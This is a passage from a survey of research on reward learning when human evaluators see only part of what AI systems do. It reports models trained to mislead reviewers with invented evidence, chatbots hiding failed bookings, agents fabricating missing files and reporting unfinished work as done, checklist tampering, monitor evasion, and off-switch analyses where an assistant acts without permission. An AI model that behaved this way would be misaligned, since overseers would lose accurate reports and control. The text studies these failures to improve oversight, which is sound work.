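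Reviewers used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, in one case a set of economic statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so reviewers had to rely more on tests.

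The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests while doing badly on the benchmark's own. In one comparison from Wen and colleagues, the trained model passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model passed 58.3%, yet the reviewer's tests caught only the original model's error. If the reviewer had drawn three tests at random from the benchmark, a program with a 26.8% pass rate would have passed all three only about 2% of the time. Training apparently favoured programs that work on the simple cases people try.

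### The missing passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for this experiment and found that the reward models for question answering received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument. Without the passage, they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

The model in training received little of the passage either, because the software cut each one to about 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time. It could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognized one, so training could improve little besides how convincing the argument sounded.

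They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, so the missing passage may not fully explain the original result.

This check also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to review, but they did not test this.

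The original team replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones.

The reply is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, whereas the reward model could not check anything. The experiment shows that training against a judge with so little information can produce answers that mislead people. But it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this, and the size of the effect may depend heavily on the missing passages.

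### Learning to hide a failed booking

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a situation close to Dragan's example. Users simulated by another language model asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The chatbot's booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. The users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned the error.

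The chatbot began as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training that had behaved well in this task. Within a few rounds of training on the users' feedback, it learned three ways to avoid admitting the failure:

- It told the user that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- It carried on asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

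Since the same model behaved well before this training, the experiment is strong evidence that the feedback caused the false reports. It doesn't show how much of the problem came from the hidden error. The users disliked bad news, so their feedback favored concealing the failure, and they couldn't catch the concealment immediately because the error was hidden. Testing the same users with the error visible would help separate these two effects.

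A model may also carry this habit over to tasks where it was not trained to deceive. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards. Models that had learned to flatter users sometimes later altered a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. An overseer who read only the checklist could not tell that the work was unfinished. But Wen and colleagues object that the rewards were designed to be exploited, and Williams and colleagues note that the more severe forms of reward tampering were very rare.

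### Judging advice after seeing the consequences

A traveller who rated the chatbot after reaching the airport would not give it a thumbs-up for a flight it never booked. But waiting for real consequences is slow and lets people come to harm. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues instead simulate the consequences before asking for feedback, a method they call "hindsight simulation".

Their main example is a shopping chatbot that knows the features of three products. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, but must ask the chatbot which products meet it. The customer then buys one product or none. Under ordinary feedback, the customer rates the chatbot immediately. Under hindsight feedback, the customer rates it after a simulation shows whether the purchase met the requirement.

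The simulation does not use what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by overselling a product. The simulation can make mistakes, but the chatbot's statements cannot cause a favourable one.

Liang and colleagues give a score of −1 if the customer buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,500 and $1,800, buying the more expensive one scores 0.83.

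They trained chatbots using a language model as the customer. With immediate feedback, one chatbot earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases scored −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41, but the purchases scored 0.18. With a smaller, less accurate simulator, the purchases still scored 0.12.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants gave one rating before learning the outcome and one after. Those who had bought something then chose whether to keep or return it.

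| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

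Liang and colleagues compared the same kind of training with and without information about the outcome, so their study is better evidence that limited information causes false claims than the booking experiment is. However, language models gave all the feedback used in training, and the people in the study only tested the finished chatbots.

Hindsight also leaves some errors undetected, because participants who bought nothing learned nothing new afterwards. If the chatbot wrongly told them that no television had 8K resolution, they would never find out that one did.

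The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that when an evaluator sees N steps ahead, the events left out can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with ten steps of hindsight and about 0.05 with fifty. Reviewers therefore need a long simulation to catch harm that develops slowly.

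Even a long simulation may leave out other people. In Dragan's example, an evaluator with hindsight might see the user enjoying dinner and confirm the thumbs-up. The evaluator would penalize the assistant only if they also saw the other party arrive and find its table gone.

### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Language-model agents now work through long tasks and report to someone who may read only the summary. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not obtain a file they needed. In the most severe cases, an agent wrote the missing document itself, such as a medical record or a policy report, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if it were the real file. The paper reports similar behaviour across several subject areas and model families.

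*DecepEval* (2026) put agents under pressure to deliver. In one coding task, the prompt warned that an honest report would bring an immediate penalty. The agent understood that the defect was still there, but used limited test results to overstate how much it had finished. More often, agents recognized the true situation but left the problems out of their reports.

Developers have seen related problems in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes the system card, or safety report, that the AI company Anthropic published with its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The card draws on 886 internal work sessions and describes six recurring kinds of failure. Mythos 5 sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort, and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic also reports that the later Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and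 more often follows instructions to lie.

Not every measure has worsened. According to Digital Applied (2026), the June system card reports that 4.6% of Fable 5's code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. This is a large improvement if the test detects the newer model's misleading summaries as well as the older one's.

These reports show that agents sometimes present failed work as finished, but they don't show that limited review taught them to do so. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests a general incentive to finish the task, which could come from automatic rewards as easily as from human approval. In the coding case from *DecepEval*, the prompt included a reason to mislead. An agent that skips a check may also believe its guess is correct. To find out whether limited review causes this behavior, a developer would have to train otherwise identical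 agents with reviewers who see different amounts of the work, much as Liang and colleagues did with chatbots.

### Tired reviewers and later training

So far this section has treated the reviewer's abilities as fixed while the model changes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents also makes people worse at reviewing them. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who delegate most of a task also get less practice at it, so they are less prepared to notice when something goes wrong.

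Mitchell and colleagues worry that a tired reviewer may accept any explanation that reads smoothly, and that training on these approvals then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such outputs give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

Reviewers' attention could change what an agent learns. In an invented example, an agent has failed at a task. If it admits the failure, reviewers approve its report 30% of the time. If it claims success, they approve unless they check the work, which always reveals the failure. When reviewers check a fraction c of reports, they approve a false claim 1 − c of the time, so admitting failure gets more approval only if c is above 70%. A reviewer who checks 80% of reports in the morning trains the agent to be honest, but if the same reviewer checks only 50% by late afternoon, the agent learns to claim success.

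Reviewers could also change the result by approving honest reports of failure more often. If they approved 60% of them, checking a little more than 40% of the work would be enough.

The evidence for the full cycle is incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This supports the claim that people review agents superficially. But theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and they call the cycle a "potential" one.

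They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

Developers can measure part of the problem by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these tests, along with giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and checking whether reviews are getting faster while approval rates stay the same. They warn that employers could also use such monitoring to judge workers' performance.

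### Automatic checks and AI reviewers

Training need not depend on a person's approval if a reliable automatic check is available. Such a check does not get tired, and it can examine more than a person has time for. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, which for programs meant passing all of the benchmark's tests instead of the two simplest. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled reviewers much less often. Chandna and colleagues also got their improvement from an automated judge, once they had given it the passage.

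Many tasks have no such check, and existing checks may cover only part of what matters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that checking only the final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a guess with an invented explanation. An agent with enough access may also rewrite the tests. A language model judge can evaluate more kinds of work, but its blind spots then become part of the reward.

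In the booking task, Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a reviewer to remove conversations from the training data if it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. This stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but it instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter often missed. Users would probably have discovered a false booking eventually, but someone who had changed their mind about the trip would have no reason to check.

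AI can also help a human reviewer by criticizing an answer, writing tests or dividing the work into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtle errors that mislead people, so a method that works on ordinary mistakes may not work on these. They tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had identified deliberately planted flaws in another model's code almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own trained model.

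## Correcting feedback for what the evaluator saw and believed

Standard RLHF treats an evaluator's approval as a response to what the machine did. One possible repair is to treat it as a response to what the evaluator believed the machine did. If someone approves of a robot hand because they think it has grasped a ball, the learner should conclude that they value grasping, even though the hand was only in front of the ball. To do this, the learner needs a model of the evaluator's beliefs. Lang and colleagues found that even with a perfect model, the learner may be unable to infer some of the evaluator's values.

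### What approval of a dry wall reveals

The owner of the damp wall believes that a dry wall has a 90% chance of meaning a repaired pipe and a 10% chance of meaning paint over a leak. Suppose the learner knows this. It doesn't know the value x of a repair or the value y of a paint job, but it observes that the owner's approval of a dry wall is 8. It can conclude that

0.9x + 0.1y = 8

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The last column of the table accounts for the costs of repairing (3) and painting (1).

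| Value of a repair | Value of painting over | Approval of a dry wall | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 8 | Repair |
| 11 | −19 | 8 | Repair |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | Paint |

The top row shows the owner's real values. A learner that settles on the bottom row infers that the owner doesn't mind leaks, and it paints over them because painting is cheaper. More approvals of dry walls would only repeat the same equation, so the learner can't infer from this feedback that painting over a leak is bad.

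The learner needs a case in which the owner believes something different. Suppose the owner has heard bad reports about a rival agent and thinks its dry walls are only 50% likely to hide a repaired pipe. The owner's approval of those walls is 0, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 0. Solving the two equations gives x = 10 and y = −10. If the learner has only comparisons, it can still work out that the approvals differ by 8, so 0.4(x − y) = 8 and a repair is worth 20 more than a paint job. That is enough for the learner to choose the repair.

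In this example, the owner never looked behind a wall and may have been wrong about every one of them. The method worked because the owner's beliefs varied and the learner knew what they were. For a similar reason, random noise can do less harm than aliasing. Lang and colleagues prove that if observations are noisy but still carry some information about every difference, the returns can be determined from the comparisons of an evaluator who reasons correctly. The learner doesn't need to know what the evaluator observed each time.

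### The ambiguity that remains

Lang and colleagues put the evaluator's beliefs into a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each possible behaviour. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that behaviour after that observation. Multiplying B by the true returns G gives the apparent returns, and the evaluator's choices depend only on those.

A change to G has no effect on the evaluator's choices if it averages out to zero under every belief the evaluator holds. The set of all such changes is the *kernel* of B. In the dry-wall example, adding 1 to the value of a repair and subtracting 9 from the value of painting is in the kernel, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. This change turns the top row of the table into the middle one.

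Not every change in the kernel is possible, however. A return is a sum of rewards for individual states, so changing the reward for one state changes the return of every course of behaviour that passes through it. If Γ is the rule that adds up the rewards, the *image* of Γ is the set of all return functions that some choice of rewards could produce. The *ambiguity* consists of the changes that are both possible and undetectable:

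ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Theorem 5.2 in the paper states that a return function fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when it has the form

G + G′ + c

where G′ is in the ambiguity and c is a constant. The constant is harmless, but G′ can change which policy is best. Unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs would not remove it. The learner would need some further assumption about what people value.

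When the evaluator sees everything, the kernel contains only zero, and the theorem reduces to the standard result that comparisons determine returns up to a constant. When the evaluator sees only part of what happens, more than one return function can fit the feedback, and Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of them lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does. A learner that models the evaluator's beliefs correctly can therefore still do worse if it picks one of these functions.

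### Belief-aware learning on the installer examples

Lang and colleagues tried the correction on their two software-installation examples, where standard learning had produced hidden errors, needless logs and unfinished work. They gave the learner a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities and beliefs, and set the penalty r to 1 throughout.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard learning | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
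|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop after the drivers | Stop after the drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stop after Python | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

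Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of the four settings, while standard learning found it in none.

The NumPy task has no ambiguity. The kernel of B includes changes that raise the value of a quiet installation while lowering the value of stopping after Python, or the reverse, because both leave a silent log. But the agent's other attempts fix the value of stopping at 0, which rules out these changes. The trusting evaluator's approval of a silent log is 4.5 and the distrustful evaluator's is 0.5, but the learner recovers the same value for a quiet installation from either one, since 4.5 / 0.9 and 0.5 / 0.1 both equal 5.

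The CUDA task does have an ambiguity, because a successful installation prints the same message whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, the learner could add 10 to the value of successes with error messages suppressed and subtract 10 from the value of the others without contradicting any feedback. The learner would then have a strong incentive to suppress errors.

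The learner also can't be sure how much of the feedback on a silent log to attribute to stopping and how much to a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the top row to this ambiguity. They describe the success in the row below as luck, because the theory predicts ambiguity there too. The learner may have been luckier in that case because its policy could tolerate a larger error. Suppose it values successes correctly but undervalues stopping. With a 50% belief, undervaluing stopping by just over 1 makes a hidden failure look better than a logged one, so the agent hides errors. With a 90% belief and a 10% chance of success, stopping still looks best unless it is undervalued by more than 3.5. All ten training runs in each setting gave the same policy, so the luck probably came from how the training procedure chose among the rewards that fit the feedback.

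The corrected agent can also look worse to the evaluator than the uncorrected one. When CUDA is unlikely to install, the corrected agent rightly stops after installing the drivers, but the evaluator prefers an agent that makes the pointless attempt. A developer who measured success by approval would conclude that the correction had made the agent worse.

### Errors in the assumed belief

In practice, a developer would have to estimate the evaluator's beliefs. Theorem 5.4 in the same paper covers small mistakes in that estimate, provided that there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the real one by at most a small amount ρ, then

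error in the inferred returns ≤ ρ × (size of the true returns) × Q

Q depends on the evaluator's real beliefs and on how rewards add up. It is large when very different returns would lead to nearly the same feedback. The theorem also implies a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

The NumPy example shows why Q matters. Suppose the learner's estimate of the evaluator's belief is off by 10 percentage points. If the learner assumes 80% for the trusting evaluator, it values a quiet installation at 4.5 / 0.8, or about 5.6, and still chooses normal logging. If it assumes 20% for the distrustful evaluator, it values a quiet installation at only 2.5, less than the 4 it assigns to a success with verbose logging, so it goes back to producing long logs. The same error matters more in the second case because an evaluator who almost never believes something provides little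 evidence about how much they would value it.

A learner may also have to infer the state for itself. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give the example of a chat assistant that receives a user's words but not the user's goals or beliefs. Their learner estimates a model of the hidden state from recorded interactions, uses it to update a belief about that state at each step, and fits a reward to people's comparisons. They divide the possible error in the reward into three parts: sampling error, which shrinks as people make more comparisons; error from the inexact model, which more comparisons do not remove; and error from an adjustment that keeps the calculation stable when the data are uninformative.

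Mistakes in the model could accumulate as the learner updates its belief again and again. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if

α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap for different current states, so it is high when the current state has little effect on the next one. κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, α is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the limit for a single step. But a leak that lasts until someone fixes it makes κ_P zero, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The learner's belief about the leak might still be accurate, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. This work concerns the learner's mistaken beliefs rather than the evaluator's, but a developer who had to infer an evaluator's beliefs from indirect evidence would face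 the same difficulty, and more feedback would not correct a wrong model.

### Beliefs about features

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré replace beliefs about whole courses of behaviour with beliefs about a limited number of features, such as whether code is simple or contains a security flaw. Each course of behaviour has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator has a belief about that strength. The evaluator's score is

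score = Σ (believed strength of each feature) × (value of that feature)

The learner uses the scores and the evaluator's beliefs to infer the value of each feature, then applies those values to the features' true strengths. This covers evaluators who can't see everything, as well as those who see everything but misunderstand some of it.

One of the paper's examples is a reviewer who scores blocks of code. The version below is slightly simplified, and the scores are invented. The reviewer notices the security flaw in one block but misses the flaw in another.

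| Code block | What the reviewer believes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with an obvious flaw | Valid, with a flaw | −15 |
| Mostly valid, with a syntax error | Mostly valid, with a syntax error | 3 |
| Valid and simple | Valid and simple | 6 |
| Valid, with a subtle flaw | Valid | 5 |

Without the top row, the reviewer never believes that a flaw is present, so a learner could assign flaws any value, even a large positive one, without contradicting the scores. The top row lets the learner infer that validity is worth 5 and a flaw is worth −20. It then scores the block with the subtle flaw at −15 instead of the reviewer's 5.

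Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if no ambiguity remains. One way to guarantee this is to show the evaluator examples varied enough that the true features of any possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features the evaluator believed were present in those examples. In particular, the evaluator has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes, which is much less demanding than never missing a flaw. However, the learner must be able to recognize a subtle flaw and know that the evaluator missed it.

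### Models that cover the true one

A developer is unlikely to know exactly which features a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model can replace the true one. One model *covers* another if, for every set of values in the second, the first has a set of values that produces the same returns and the same feedback. They prove that a learner can still infer the correct returns from a covering model, provided that the covering model is complete.

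A broader model covers more possibilities but can introduce more ambiguity. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares, inspired by the robot hand. The evaluator watches from below and can't tell how far away the hand and the button are. The evaluator values pressing only when the hand is over the button, and doesn't care about the scene's orientation. A model with a separate reward for pressing in each of the 16 arrangements covers the evaluator's own model. But it could assign a positive reward to a press in one arrangement and a negative reward to a press in its mirror image, and the two would cancel out in the evaluator's view. Requiring mirrored and rotated arrangements to have equal rewards removes this ambiguity. The designers must be right that orientation doesn't matter, but they don't need to know the evaluator's actual features.

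For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose building the covering model from a large pretrained model. Its internal activations would stand in for the list of features. The method has two steps:

1. A version of the model that understands only as much as the evaluator reads what the evaluator saw. Training fits a simple linear scoring function to its activations so that it predicts the evaluator's feedback.
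2. The full model reads everything that happened, and developers apply the same scoring function to its activations.

If the evaluator's only disadvantage is missing information, developers could use the same reward model to fit the feedback and to score the agent, withholding that information only during fitting. For a home-repair agent, they would fit the model using only the photographs of the walls and copies of the bills that the owner saw, then apply it to the agent's full record of each job. Standard RLHF does not restrict the reward model's inputs this way during fitting.

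An evaluator who misunderstands what they see is harder to imitate. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. An instruction might change the model's answers without changing its internal activations, in which case the scoring function would still treat the evaluator as having the model's knowledge. An earlier version might have different blind spots from a person's.

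The proposal also assumes that a linear calculation can translate the model's activations into human concepts, which research on interpreting language models gives some support. If people give comparisons instead of scores, the theory's guarantee also requires the activations to have a constant total strength, which isn't usually true of real models.

The paper contains no experiments, and no published work appears to have tested the full proposal. Lang and Forré recommend starting with simulated evaluators in small environments, where researchers know the evaluator's beliefs and can calculate the ambiguity. They also suggest separately checking whether a model can reproduce a person's beliefs, since they regard this as the most doubtful assumption.

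### Paying for full observations

A full observation can supply information that a belief model lacks. If the owner of the damp wall opens up one painted wall and scores it at −10, the learner knows y and can solve the original equation to get x = 10.

Occasional random inspections can also work without a belief model because, like the imperfect damp meter, they lower the average approval for painting. But if the agent can tell in advance which walls the owner will inspect, it can repair those and paint the rest, even if the owner inspects half the walls.

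In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) tested a problem of this kind with an agent moving around a grid of 25 squares that contained a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond, and each attempt ended when it reached either object or had taken 32 steps. At the start of each attempt, the diamond's square and the ghost's square were each randomly assigned to be with or without oversight. If the agent reached an object on a square without oversight, the training system recorded only that it had reached one of the two objects, not which one. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could behave differently there.

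The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- *Naive training* gave −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching anything else. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek out nearby ghosts that were not.
- *Data filtering* used only the attempts whose endings the system could identify. It failed to learn the task however long training continued. Filtering with full knowledge of every ending eventually succeeded on a similarly reduced amount of data, so the shortage of data was not the main problem. The likely reason is that the filtered examples never showed what to do at a square without oversight.
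- *Gradient routing* used a network with two modules, one for diamonds and one for ghosts. When the system could identify an ending, only the matching module learned from it. Both modules could learn from the other attempts, which earned a reward for reaching either square. After training, the researchers used only the diamond module.

With 5% oversight, gradient routing performed about as well as the other methods with 30%, and it had some success even with 1%. Cloud and colleagues suggest that a few identified endings get each module started, and that the module then absorbs related behaviour from the unidentified attempts. The diamond module becomes better at reaching diamonds in general, including diamonds without oversight.

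Cloud and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic. The method also assumes that the network still behaves sensibly with one module switched off. A home-repair agent might use many of the same skills for repairing and painting, which could make the two hard to separate.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, have since applied a version of the method to language models. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model worked on arithmetic puzzles that it could also pass by cheating, and an automatic monitor recognized only one kind of cheating. When the researchers penalized the attempts the monitor flagged, the model stopped that kind of cheating but used another on about 26% of attempts, none of which the monitor would have flagged. With gradient routing, all kinds of cheating fell to almost zero, and the model solved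 about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before this training. The researchers also trained the model on separate programming problems where it couldn't cheat, so they still needed one source of reliable rewards.

Developers who can afford only a few accurate judgements have to decide how to divide their budget between those and cheaper, less reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice using language tasks with yes-or-no answers. They set notional prices of $1 for an accurate answer and $0.10 for an unreliable answer from a small model. They trained a larger model on the unreliable answers, then on the accurate ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks.

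| Budget | Accuracy | Share of answers that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap answers worked best on a small budget, buying only accurate ones worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. With $257 to spend, nine-tenths of the answers were cheap ones, which used only about half the money. Larger models tended to need fewer accurate answers, probably because they already contained much of the knowledge that the training had to bring out.

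Lang and colleagues similarly suggest mixing cheap partial observations with costly full ones, but the best proportions could be very different for aliased feedback. In Mallen and Belrose's experiments, the small model's answers were right often enough to push the larger model in a useful direction. The owner's judgements of painted walls from partial observations are wrong every time, so collecting more of them only reinforces painting. Mallen and Belrose also measured how well a model answered fixed questions, whereas an agent in training can change its behaviour to produce more of the cases that such judgements get wrong.

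Which cases are checked also matters. Mallen and Belrose trained a model on cheap answers, then bought accurate ones for the examples it was least certain about. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the variation between runs. A model trained on the owner's approvals would be confident about every dry wall, so an inspector following this rule would look elsewhere. Random inspections would at least open up some of the painted walls.

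## Assistants and people who each see what the other does not

A machine can treat a person's wishes as unknown and keep learning about them as it works, rather than turning the person's approval into a fixed score before it starts. In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does and says.

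Early studies of assistance games assumed that the person and the assistant both saw the full state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives each their own observations and looks for the best pair of policies, one for each. Finding that pair is generally even harder than solving a POMDP. However, *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a program, AssistanceZero, that gave effective help in Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

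Giving an assistant the same reward as the person can remove its incentive to hide errors. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs CUDA on a computer with logging switched off. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running it is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and gets 0. With a log, they run it only when CUDA works and get 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore switches logging on, and the log is worth having, unlike the long logs that overjustification produced.

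### Why a helpful assistant might hide information

Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation interference* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the person more information. They prove that an assistant never needs to interfere if the person can work out everything the assistant observes. If the person can't, the assistant may be able to communicate only by hiding something.

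Suppose the person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software. If the assistant can't tell the person, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the person picks will work.

Someone who doesn't know how the assistant edits the list learns less from the shorter one, but someone who does know can use it to tell which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some best pair of policies always avoids interference when interference is judged in this way, by the assistant's whole policy. The assistant also wouldn't need to edit the list if it could message the person without any drawbacks, but real messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

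An assistant may also interfere with what a person sees to learn what they want. Suppose someone is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which matters little to them. The assistant would learn more by making one look like a graphics-processing machine, because it later has to choose between the two kinds of machine for the person. This is unnecessary if the person and the assistant can talk, or if they have agreed on a code in which the choice of brand stands for something else.

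Human error provides another reason. Suppose one of two command options is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A manual page shows which option is better and by how much, while a short summary shows only which is better. The person chooses according to the Boltzmann formula. With β = 1, the expected values are

manual: ½ × 7e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

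The summary does better because a person who knows that the difference is only 1 picks the wrong option 27% of the time, while a person who expects a difference of 4 does so less than 2% of the time. But if β is 0.5, the manual does better, 3.71 to 3.52, so the assistant has to know how error-prone the person is. Emmons and colleagues also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't include its length.

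### When a helpful assistant acts without permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait for a person to allow or stop the action. If the person knows everything relevant and chooses rationally, a robot that is unsure what the person wants does best to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that waiting can stop being the best choice when each side has information the other lacks.

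In the paper's main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, so the expected payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The increase comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The person would have refused to run it because they couldn't tell it from modern code.

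When one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision. But a better-informed person should not always get more say. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three versions and two types of code.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to wait for their decision every time. If they see the whole number, they refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1. Both decisions are right for type B and wrong for type A, so the assistant now does best to run type A without asking. The expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer decisions.

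Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it wait less. In one family of examples, a single extra message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. Extra information and extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but they can change which plan achieves it. If the assistant can report everything it observes, at least one best plan has it wait every time.

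Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant bypassing someone can be a concern even when it does so for that person's benefit, because a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. A developer might therefore accept a lower payoff to keep the person in control.

### An executive supervising a coding agent

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines when an AI system should ask for oversight. The system proposes an action and either carries it out or asks first. If it asks, the person can trust it or step in. Only the person knows how much they value each outcome, and only the system knows whether the proposal is sound. Each round brings a new situation that doesn't depend on earlier actions, which makes the mathematics manageable.

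In one example, a chief executive with no technical background supervises an AI coding agent that proposes to rewrite part of a login system. The agent has read the code and found a hidden timing bug that the rewrite would expose, causing login failures at busy times. Tong uses the same payoffs as in a longer example about a warehouse robot: a sound proposal is worth 430 and a harmful one −840. The executive thinks there is a 30% chance of harm, so the rewrite looks worthwhile:

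0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

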